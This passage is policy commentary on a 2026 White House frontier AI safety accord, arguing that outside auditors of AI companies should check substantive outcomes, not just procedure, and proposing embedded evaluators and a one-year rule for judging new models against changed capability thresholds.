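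Donald Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They described it as "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

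An auditor might check only whether a company followed its procedures. Anthropic already commissions such a review about once a year, and says it covers compliance and "not substantive outcomes". That kind of auditor could confirm that Anthropic published version 2.2 properly without checking whether the company's security met the previous standard. Amodei proposes that the law should also require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to bring them in. They could see a change while it was still a draft and ask which model's results had prompted it.

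A simpler rule would require a company that changes a threshold to keep judging new models by the old wording for a year. The company could still act on the new wording, and the extra work would usually be small because it already has the old tests. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to say whether each model it released after February 2026 could do the job of an entry-level researcher.
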